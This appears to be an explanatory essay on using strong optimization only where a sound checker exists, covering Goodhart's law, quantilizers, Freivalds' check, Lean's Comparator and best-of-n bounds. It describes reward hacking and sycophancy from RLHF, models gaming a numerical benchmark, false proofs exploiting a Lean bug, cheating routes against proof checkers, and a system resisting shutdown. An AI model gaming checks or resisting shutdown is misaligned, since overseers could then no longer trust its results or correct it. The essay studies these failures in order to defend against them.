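# Optimizing hard only where results can be checked

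## The rule and the problem it answers

An optimizer is any process that searches among possible outputs for ones that score highly on some objective. A program that plans delivery routes is an optimizer, and so is the training procedure that adjusts a language model until people rate its answers well. Researchers in AI safety study what happens when an optimizer becomes very powerful but its objective is still slightly wrong. One response is a rule to use strong optimization only where a trustworthy automatic check can determine whether the objective has been met, and mild optimization wherever the objective merely stands in for what people want. Strong optimization means searching or training until the objective is as high as the optimizer can get it. Mild optimization deliberately stops well short of that maximum.

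Under this rule, developers optimize hard for correct proofs of theorems, since a computer can check a proof line by line. They optimize only mildly for good advice to patients, because no program can settle whether the advice is good. The most they can have is a score that tends to be higher when the advice is good.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Such a score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something important that is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth mentions step counts (for health) and GDP (for welfare), and describes a university department that wants good research and counts publications. At first the counting helps, because staff write more. But their time is limited, and the count leaves out originality and significance. Staff who care only about the count eventually publish many variations on one paper, so the number of publications keeps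 rising while the research gets worse.

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart's own wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a pattern seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

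Neth explains the collapse with a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the state of the world is a list of features, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. True value depends on all the features, while the proxy counts only some. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If an uncounted feature were above that level, lowering it slightly would free resources to improve a counted feature and raise the score, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

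Neth's numerical example has two goods, x and y, with true value x + y and a budget that allows any pair satisfying 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best point is about 3.32 of each, for a total near 6.64. An optimizer scored only on x ends at the point where x is about 4.25 and y is zero. If the starting point was 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it was 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so even maximizing a proxy does not always do harm. According to Neth, the result is worse than the starting point when some feature the proxy leaves out matters so much that any world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This assumption is modest for most things that people care about. The theorem also covers only the end of the process. Increasing the proxy may help for a long time first, and the model gives no way to determine when to stop.

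How bad the outcome is also depends on the proxy's errors. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails, where huge errors are rare but possible, favour it. Ten candidates will almost never include a one-in-a-million overestimate, but a billion will include about a thousand, and if those overestimates are large they will rank at the top.

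Language models are a current example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. The developers want helpful and honest answers, but the training raises predicted approval. The two mostly coincide, but people also like to hear that they are right, and Neth lists sycophancy and deception among the results. He also cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained against a simplified reward model and found a similar rise and fall in true quality.

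*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a more careful objective would help only up to a point. Training does not reliably produce a model that pursues the objective its developers specified, and in most real applications that objective is a proxy for what they intended. Together, these gaps create a persistent difference between what the developers intended and how the model behaves. This difference may never show up in ordinary use, but strong optimization can turn it into a serious failure.

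### Mild optimization

If the harm comes from optimizing too hard, one remedy is to optimize less. An agent can satisfice, which means accepting any solution that meets a set threshold. But a threshold rules out only poor solutions, so the agent could still choose an extreme one. It might also build a maximizer to find a plan that meets the threshold, since maximizing is a very effective way to do that.

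Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a fix she named the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, the range of possible actions or outputs and how likely each is before any selection. An example is the things a person might do, weighted by how likely a person is to do them. The quantilizer ranks these by the proxy, keeps a top slice such as the best tenth, and picks from that slice at random. For a language model, the base distribution can be its ordinary samples. One could generate a hundred answers, rank them with a learned grader, and return one of the ten best at random.

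MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of her work, illustrates the point with an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. Raising the rate of some other terminal illness would lower the cancer rate, and a badly specified objective might reward it. Hardly any person would do this, so it has almost no weight in the base distribution and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximizer, provided that this step is just as improbable under the base distribution.

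The protection depends on the base distribution. Taylor proves an upper limit on expected harm, but that limit is a multiple of the harm the base distribution would do by itself, and it rises as the slice gets thinner. She also shows that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, the online forum where Taylor posted the idea in September 2015, describes quantilization as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

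Neth discusses a looser kind of mild optimization, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimize the proxy while watching whether things are improving overall, stop when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, not a measurement of it. Even that can be hard to judge, because the damage may arrive late or a decline may have an unrelated cause. A powerful system might also prevent people from switching it off. These are reasons to limit the optimizer in advance where possible.

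### A sorting routine and its documentation

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a routine that sorts lists and documentation for its users. The routine has an exact specification, which is that for every input list, the output must contain the same items, each as many times as before, in ascending order. The system can write the routine in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, which is software that checks proofs written as code, and supply a proof that the routine meets the specification. If the proof passes, the routine sorts every list correctly, including lists nobody thought to test.

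When each candidate program comes with a proof that can be checked, the developers can search as hard as they like. They can generate millions of candidates, train the model on the checker's results, or take code from a system they don't trust, because how a candidate was produced doesn't affect whether its proof is valid.

The documentation has no such specification. Whether it is clear, and whether it warns readers about the problems they will run into, is a matter of judgment. The automatic substitute for that judgment is a learned grader, a model that predicts how readers would rate a text. If the system searched a million drafts for the one with the highest predicted rating, it might well pick one that the grader overrates, a long, confident draft full of reassuring phrases, perhaps with a claim about speed that nobody tested. Under the rule, the system would write a few dozen drafts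 in its ordinary way, use the grader to discard the weak ones, and give one of the rest to a person to read.

The boundary between what can and cannot be checked can move. A program can run the code examples in the documentation and compare their output with the results given in the text, so that part of the documentation can then be optimized hard. The routine also has qualities that the specification omits, such as whether another programmer can read it. Making a quality checkable takes work, because somebody has to write down exactly what it consists of.

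Engineers already do something like the strong half of the rule, optimizing hard where results can be checked. *Formal Verification*, an essay by a developer of the projects it covers, describes how a program named CryptOpt searches for fast cryptographic code. CryptOpt makes small changes to low-level code, such as reordering instructions, times each variant on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. A separate program, which has its own machine-checked proof, then verifies that the fastest version computes the same mathematical function as the original, so the search itself doesn't have to be trusted. The essay's author suggests that a language model could propose the changes instead, with the verified program still deciding what to accept. Speed is easier to score than most goals, because running time on the target machine is very nearly what the engineers want and they can measure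 it directly.

### Where the idea comes from

Later writers don't credit any one paper with founding the rule, which is better understood as a combination of ideas that developed separately. The idea of mild optimization, which the rule applies where results can't be checked, came from Taylor's quantilizer and the discussion around it. Program verification, which proves that software meets a specification, contributed the practice of trusting only a small checking program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made hard optimization against checks a routine part of building language models. In RLVR, developers train a model on the results of automatic checks, such as comparing its output with a known answer or running a suite of tests.

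People have also speculated about AI systems that can only output checkable proofs. In one version, from *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, the system's output goes only to a theorem-checking program, which reports a single bit, whether the proof was correct, and discards the proof. People learn that a theorem holds without reading anything the system wrote. The same arrangement works for every problem in the class NP, where a computer can efficiently check a certificate for any "yes" answer. If the system doesn't produce a valid certificate, the answer may be "no" or the system may have failed. *Provably safe systems* (2023) takes the idea furthest. It argues that people could demand safety proofs even from an AI whose goals they distrust, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation.

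Two related proposals limit something slightly different. *Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, hypothesizes that very powerful optimizers can be safe if they act only within a restricted part of the world. This limits where the optimizer acts, whereas the rule limits which objectives it may pursue at full strength. *Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes*, which is closer to ordinary engineering, advises developers to confine optimization to as small a module as possible and to write explicit criteria that screen out unsafe candidates.

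### Four questions that decide whether it works

A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong output, whoever produced it. Ordinary software testing can work without soundness because programmers are not looking for code that passes the tests but fails in use. A strong optimizer, however, searches through everything that passes. If a wrong output passes and is easier to find than a right one, a long enough search will probably find it. In a proof assistant, soundness depends on the kernel, the small core program that does the final checking, which is why *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes the soundness as absolute but relative to that kernel.

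Even a sound verifier checks only the statement it is given, so the specification has to be right as well. If the sorting example required only a result in ascending order, without the clause about keeping the same items, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. *Formal Verification* warns that proving the wrong property can leave people worse off than before, with a false sense of security. According to the lecture, the same danger arises when somebody translates ordinary mathematics into the proof assistant's language, since the machine may then certify a theorem that nobody meant.

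The rule also supposes that developers can push hard on one part of a task without affecting the rest. This might fail in two ways. First, a search for the fastest correct routine may return code that no person can maintain, because readability was never in the specification and competes with speed. This is Neth's uncounted feature again, in the part of the task that the rule treats as safe. Second, developers usually train one model to write both the code and the documentation, and heavy training on passing checks may change how the model behaves where there is no check.

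Finally, the rule is worth following only if enough useful work can be checked. *Provably safe systems* is optimistic about this and holds that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to state formal limits on what may happen in them. *Formal Verification* is also hopeful, but it counts defining correctness or safety for a powerful AI agent among the unsolved problems. Neth gives a reason to expect that difficulty to last. He argues that an objective broad enough to capture what people value is too complicated to write down, so any objective that can be written down leaves something out. The rule avoids this problem only for tasks so well defined that a short description covers everything anybody wanted, as it very nearly does for sorting a list.

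## What makes a verifier trustworthy

People usually judge a test by how often it gives the right verdict. A blood test that is right 99.9 percent of the time is good partly because patients can't choose their blood to fool it. A strong optimizer, however, can search for outputs that fool a verifier.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong standard

Suppose a verifier accepts every right output and also accepts one in 10,000 wrong ones. Someone who tried it on a few hundred examples would probably not see it fail. But suppose a system generates ten million attempts at a hard problem, and only ten are right. The verifier accepts those ten and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 99 percent of what it accepts is wrong.

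In that example the system generates its attempts blindly. Training a model against the verifier is worse, because the model learns to produce more of whatever passes, including any wrong outputs the verifier accepts. An error rate measured on earlier outputs then no longer applies.

This is why soundness allows no exceptions, even if wrong outputs are rare in ordinary use. Incompleteness does less damage. If a verifier rejects a right output, the search has to continue, which takes time but puts nothing false into use. When Rute (2025) asked for a better proof checker on the Lean community's forum, he was willing to accept a tool that rejected a few valid proofs it couldn't handle, but not one that accepted an invalid proof.

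Completeness still matters, because a verifier that rejects every answer is sound but useless. A verifier that recognizes only some kinds of correct answer pushes the search toward those kinds.

### Freivalds' check

A check can be sound against every possible output without redoing the work. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a claim that AB = C, where A, B and C are n × n matrices, or grids of numbers. Recomputing the product by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000.

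Freivalds' check begins only after C is fixed. The verifier flips a coin for each of n positions to get a random vector r of zeros and ones. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and accepts if the final vector equals Cr. This takes 3n² multiplications, or three million when n is 1,000. If AB = C, the two vectors are always equal, so the verifier never rejects a right answer.

Suppose AB ≠ C, and let D = AB − C. The verifier accepts only when every entry of Dr is zero. Since D is not all zeros, it has some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d·r_j + s, where s is the sum of the other terms and does not depend on r_j. We can treat the coin for r_j as the last one flipped, so that s is already fixed. The entry is then s if r_j is 0 and s + d if r_j is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the verifier accepts a wrong C with probability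 at most 1/2.

If the verifier repeats the check k times with a new random vector each time, a wrong C passes every round with probability at most 2^−k. Twenty rounds bring that probability below one in a million and take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The probability comes entirely from the verifier's coin flips. The bound doesn't depend on which wrong answers are likely, so it is the same for an accidental error as for a matrix someone designed to pass.

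The verifier's vector r must stay unknown until the product has been claimed. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed product gets only the first row wrong, giving (20, 21). Multiplying by r = (1, 1) gives (41, 93) for both the true product and the false one, because the two errors cancel, so the verifier accepts. Multiplying by r = (1, 0) gives (19, 43) for the true product and (20, 43) for the false one, so the verifier rejects. Two of the four vectors with entries 0 or 1 expose this error. A cheat who knew in advance that the verifier would use (1, 1) could pass every time by making errors that cancel.

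An optimizer might also get a wrong matrix accepted by submitting many of them. If the verifier draws new vectors for each submission, the chance that any of N wrong submissions passes is at most N × 2^−k. With 60 rounds, a billion submissions together have less than a one-in-a-billion chance. Each time the optimizer doubles its attempts, one more round keeps the bound the same.

### Interactive proofs

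Freivalds' check is a simple case of an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover, which may have unlimited computing power, claims that a function f has a certain value on an input x. A verifier, which has limited computing power and can flip coins, exchanges messages with the prover and then either outputs a value or rejects.

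Two error rates describe such a procedure. The completeness error is the highest probability, over all inputs, that the verifier fails to output f(x) when the prover follows the procedure. The soundness error is the highest probability, over all inputs and prover strategies, that the verifier outputs a value other than f(x). Freivalds' check has a completeness error of zero and a soundness error of at most 2^−k. Thaler writes in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* that the soundness condition has to hold even when the prover has unlimited computing power and is trying to trick the verifier. This suits the rule because developers may not know how capable their optimizer is.

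Interaction lets a verifier check claims that seem to have no short proof. Take two networks with the same number of nodes, and a prover who claims that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

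Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, a result known as IP = PSPACE. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, explains that a phone could in principle monitor a powerful but untrusted supercomputer. The prover does most of the computation. Naive implementations would have taken trillions of years even for very short computations. Provers now need far less computation than they did a decade ago, but general-purpose systems still require a fair amount of it.

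Thaler distinguishes interactive proofs from arguments, which offer a weaker guarantee. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one takes an enormous amount of computing power, such as the amount needed to break a cryptosystem. An argument is therefore sound only if the optimizer lacks that much computing power.

### The trusted base

A soundness theorem describes an abstract procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that the program and machine carrying it out are correct. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean anything. For Freivalds' check, it includes the code that multiplies and compares, the hardware, and the source of random numbers. If a cheat can predict the random numbers, the 2^−k bound no longer holds.

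Small engineering choices can also make the program differ from the procedure that the theorem describes, even though the theorem is still true. Computers often store numbers in rounded form, so A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when C is right. A programmer who wants to avoid false rejections will allow a small difference, and then a wrong C with small enough errors can pass.

### Six kinds of checker

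The common checkers differ mainly in what a strong optimizer could exploit. The table lists them from the hardest to exploit to the easiest.

| Checker | What it does | What an optimizer could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-checked proof | Checks every step against fixed rules of logic | Bugs in the kernel or the software around it |
| Direct computation on an exhibited object | Tests an object for every required property | Mistakes in a program written for one problem |
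| High-precision numerical match | Compares a value with a reference to many digits | Formulas fitted to the digits |
| Test suite | Runs a program on chosen inputs | Any input that the tests leave out |
| Answer matching | Compares a final answer with a known one | Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning |
| Learned grader | Predicts how people would judge the output | Anything that raises the score without improving the output |

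The order is a judgment about typical cases, and the first two can change places. For example, nobody knows whether there are three 10 × 10 grids of digits, each with every digit once in every row and column, such that laying any two on top of each other gives all 100 ordered pairs of digits. But a few lines of code, far fewer than in Lean's kernel, could completely check a proposed trio. The kernel generally comes first because one program serves every problem, so many people have reason to look for its mistakes, while each new kind of object needs a new checking program.

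The grids come from HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems described in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026). Many of its problems ask for a closed form, an exact finite formula, for a number known so far only approximately. The benchmark accepts a formula if its value agrees with a reference to as many as 20 digits. Such agreement is strong evidence that the formula is right, but a search over enough formulas will eventually find one that agrees by chance, and a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit any 20 digits. To discourage fitting, the problem text shows the model at most five significant figures.

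More often, code produced the right digits without giving a formula, for instance by evaluating an integral numerically. Wang and colleagues forbid this and use a language model to look for violations. Among answers that had passed the numerical check, it flagged 50 from one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro, while the best model solved 13 problems in all. Wang and colleagues conclude that numerical agreement alone would greatly overstate what the models can do. They also acknowledge that the language model may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but valid answers, so the verification depends partly on a learned grader as well as on arithmetic.

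A numerical match can be a good first step toward a proof. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed a formula for an integral from the physics and mathematics of spinors, and its value matched the reference to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues then gave a derivation, which was needed to prove the formula because no number of matching digits could.

Test suites are weaker because passing one doesn't prove that a program handles untested inputs correctly. A fixed suite is like Freivalds' check with a vector known in advance, since a program can store the expected results and return them. Drawing random tests after the program is finished prevents this, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Every wrong matrix fails Freivalds' check for at least half of the possible vectors, whereas a wrong sorting routine might fail on one list in a trillion, which random tests would almost never include.

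Answer matching works only where somebody already knows the answer. *FrontierMath*, a set of hard mathematics problems, relies on it. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that, for ease of grading, every answer is an integer or another easily described expression. If the answer key is right, so is a matching answer. But developers go wrong when they treat a match as a sign of good reasoning, because a model can also guess or make two errors that cancel. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of passing.

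Learned graders are the least trustworthy verifiers because nobody can prove anything like a soundness bound for them. A grader's accuracy is an average over outputs similar to its training data, and optimization moves outputs away from that range.

### How Comparator checks a Lean proof

A Lean proof deserves its top ranking only if the kernel checks it, and a malicious file could prevent that. Lean is also a programming language, so a proof file can contain code that runs during compilation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, the check marks in the editor are enough.

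Verifiers have already accepted false proofs. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute warned that the Lean community had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial cases. In the discussion that followed, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a theorem-proving model, were false. They exploited a bug in an older version of Lean that sometimes filled a gap in a proof with a placeholder without warning. Listing the axioms each proof relied on would have revealed the placeholder.

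Comparator is the Lean developers' tool for such cases. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to grade AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works in one container, an isolated software environment, and Comparator checks the submission in another. Neither has network access. Comparator takes a trusted file with the statement and an untrusted file with the proof, and its design blocks six classes of cheating:

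- A model could alter its own copy of Lean or of the problem, but this has no effect because only the source text of its proof leaves its container.
- A proof file could contain code that interferes with the verdict during compilation, so Comparator compiles it in a sandbox, where a program can change very little, and reaches the verdict outside.
- A submission could prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, so Comparator requires the statement to be identical to the trusted one.
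- A submission could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, so Comparator also compares every definition that the statement depends on.
- A submission could assume what it should prove, so Comparator allows no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.
- A submission could slip a step past the kernel, so Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

Adamczewski and Bloom write that people still have to trust the kernel, Comparator itself and its sandbox. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, adds the operating system and hardware under the sandbox. It also warns users not to compile the submission on the same machine beforehand, because hostile code could change the trusted statement. Users can have a second, independently written kernel check the proof, so that in principle only one of the two needs to be correct. The kernel is a weak point,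 since in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug in it that a malicious proof could exploit even under Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Some forms of question are also easy to game. Suppose the trusted file requires the solver to fill in "true" or "false" for the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem, and to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver could fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a problem leaves a definition open. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this by asking for a proof of a fixed statement or of its negation. One problem originally asked for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points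 at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms leave it undecided, so the benchmark replaces the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

### Hand-written verifiers

Adamczewski and Bloom chose formal proofs partly because they were unhappy with benchmarks that check mathematical objects given as answers. They discuss HorizonMath and *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of 50 problems from Epoch AI, the research organization where Adamczewski works. Each problem in the Epoch set has its own verifier program.

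They first object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to exhibit. They also point out that passing may be only evidence of a solution, since Epoch allows verifiers that provide strong numerical evidence short of a proof. Finally, these checks can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. If none exists, the task has no solution, which Epoch estimates is true of 10 to 40 percent of its problems. With formal proofs, a model can usually still solve the task by proving that the conjecture is false.

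The most important objection here is that soundness depends on code that somebody has to write for each problem. As evidence that such code is error-prone, Adamczewski and Bloom cite two problems that Epoch AI withdrew in July 2026. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath* (2026), one asked for a surface with many singularities (points where a surface is not smooth, such as the tip of a cone). The other asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot has unknotting number 1, meaning that passing one strand through another once can untie it. Epoch concluded that the verifiers would not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

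This was a failure of completeness, so it is only indirect evidence about soundness. In its notice, Epoch mentions no wrong solution that passed. The failure does show how hard it is to write a program that recognizes every right answer. A month earlier, Epoch changed the wording of the surface problem because its verifier could not yet handle one method a solver might use. In September it withdrew another problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

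Some objects are much easier to check. The Epoch set also includes the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check all 222,778 pairs of rows, with little room for error in the code. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic credited a solution to three people and the company's model Claude.

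Formal verification can also miss correct arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model may find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, often because the argument relies on standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library. The model then has to prove those results too, which can take more work than the argument itself.

When a verifier accepts a solution to one of Epoch AI's own problems, Epoch AI records the acceptance on the problem's page. It raises the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution (*About FrontierMath*, 2026).

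## How much pressure a pass/fail check applies

A sorting routine with a valid proof of correctness may still leak private data through its running time, because the specification doesn't mention time. Whether a long search makes such flaws more common depends on how far the search moves the output from what the model ordinarily writes. For a pass/fail check, a short calculation gives both that distance and an upper limit on the extra harm.

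### Drawing until something passes

The simplest search samples outputs from a model until one passes the check. The model learns nothing between samples, so they all come from the same base distribution. Let p be the chance that a sample passes, and let P(y) be the chance that it is a particular output y.

Suppose y passes. The search ends with y on the first draw with probability P(y), on the second with probability (1 − p)P(y), because the first draw has to fail, on the third with probability (1 − p)²P(y), and so on. These terms add up to P(y)/p. Every passing output therefore becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and every failing output has probability zero. If one passing routine was three times as likely as another, it still is. The result is the base distribution conditioned on passing.

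The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. If an output passes the check with probability p, each passing output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is ln(1/p). If one routine in 100 passes, the search takes 100 draws on average and the divergence is about 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

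*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives these formulas for a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, in which a model generates answers until one reaches a set reward. Developers seldom know p, so the paper also shows how to estimate ln(1/p) from the number of draws. If the search succeeds on draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), which equals ln(1/p) on average. A search that succeeds on its 100th draw gives an estimate of 5.2 nats. Any single estimate is rough, since a search that succeeds on its first draw gives zero whatever the value of p.

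The same reasoning limits harm that the check doesn't cover. Let c(y) be the harm of output y, which is never negative. The expected harm of one ordinary draw is the sum of P(y)c(y) over all outputs. Searching removes the failing outputs from that sum and multiplies the remaining terms by 1/p. Since no term is negative, removing some can't increase the sum, so expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/p. If one ordinary routine in a million leaks data and one in 100 passes, then at most one accepted routine in 10,000 leaks.

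Harm reaches this limit only if every leaky routine passes. If leaky routines pass as often as the others, their share among accepted routines stays at one in a million. The bound covers the worst case, which matters when nobody knows how likely leaky routines are to pass.

### The smallest possible shift

A cleverer procedure can find a passing output with fewer draws, but it can't do so with a smaller divergence. Let S be the conditioned distribution, and let Q be any other distribution that lies wholly on passing outputs. For every passing output, P(y) = p × S(y). It follows that ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/S) + ln(1/p), and averaging over Q gives

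KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖S) + ln(1/p).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So ln(1/p) is the minimum, and only plain conditioning reaches it.

No other procedure that always returns a passing output has a better worst-case limit on harm. Any such procedure raises the total probability of passing outputs from p to 1, so at least one of them becomes at least 1/p times as likely. If that output is the only harmful one, expected harm rises by at least the same factor.

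With a pass/fail score, the search is a quantilizer. Every passing output ranks above every failing one, so if a fraction p of the base distribution passes, the passing outputs are its top fraction p. The search picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities, exactly as a quantilizer with q = p would. For Taylor's quantilizers, MIRI gives an upper bound on expected cost of 10 times the base distribution's for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

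*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates earlier results and asks when they apply. One result is that if developers cap how much more likely any action can become than it is under the base distribution, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score under that cap. The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If they can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, ordinary outputs may do little harm on average only because the two cancel, and selection could keep the bad effects while discarding the good ones. Carey concludes that only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee in that case.

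### What a graded score adds

Many searches use a graded score instead. The most common is best-of-n, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so best-of-n raises its probability by a factor of at most n. Developers can always raise this limit by choosing a larger n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the same one rarely comes up twice. The table compares the bound with the divergence of best-of-n under a pass/fail check that one draw in 100 passes, with ties broken at random.

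| Draws (n) | Divergence with a graded score (nats) | Divergence with a pass/fail check, p = 1/100 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.6 |

The pass/fail column stops rising because all passing outputs tie, so once one has turned up, further draws add nothing. The simplest case in Beirami and colleagues' paper is a model with two equally likely outputs, only one of which earns a reward. The divergence in that case never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes.

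A graded search also has a ceiling, which it reaches when it always returns the single highest-scoring output, but for long texts that ceiling is very high. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a search algorithm to find text that one reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found was 133 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and had a probability of roughly e^−1340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Always returning that text would mean a divergence of about 1,340 nats from Llama 2-chat.

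Graded scores also tempt developers to keep optimizing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the quantilizer's risk setting as a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Raising n in best-of-n works the same way, since the score usually keeps improving. With a pass/fail check, developers have no higher score to pursue after a pass.

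A comment on Carey's post applies this to teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Any of them can raise scores by teaching to the test, but their students then learn less. If every extra point brings more money, they all have a reason to do it. If pay depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who expect to reach it anyway can teach properly, though weak ones will still teach to the test. This assumes that good teachers care somewhat about real learning. A reply adds that nobody has shown a limit on how much teaching to the test can inflate scores. If every teacher exploits the test as far as possible, choosing among those who pass doesn't help.

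### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues work out how badly rare, huge errors can mislead an optimizer. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Income is an example. Human height is light-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

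Developers who train against a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail. If the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

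Suppose ordinary outputs average a score of zero, and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t. If a model produced outputs scoring above 1,000 in 1 percent of cases and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by at least about 10, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million in 0.001 percent of cases, the average would rise by about the same amount, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

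If those extreme scores are errors, the average true value is no better than before. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds how much the average reward can change, using the divergence and the tails of the reward under the original model.

The divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when some outputs become far more likely. In the first case, outputs that had a one-in-a-billion chance become ten million times as likely, but they add little to the average because they make up only 1 percent of the total. A harm concentrated on them could also become ten million times as likely. Drawing until something passes makes every passing output more likely by the same factor, 1/p, so a small divergence means that no output becomes much more likely.

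A pass mark doesn't fix a bad score, however. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among outputs whose score reaches a threshold. If the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the chosen outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. For example, suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/(1,000x³) for x above 0.1. The average quality of accepted outputs is then about 2.2 with a threshold of 2, 0.6 with a threshold of 6, and 0.15 with a threshold of 20. Very high quality is so rare that nearly all outputs above the higher thresholds pass because of error.

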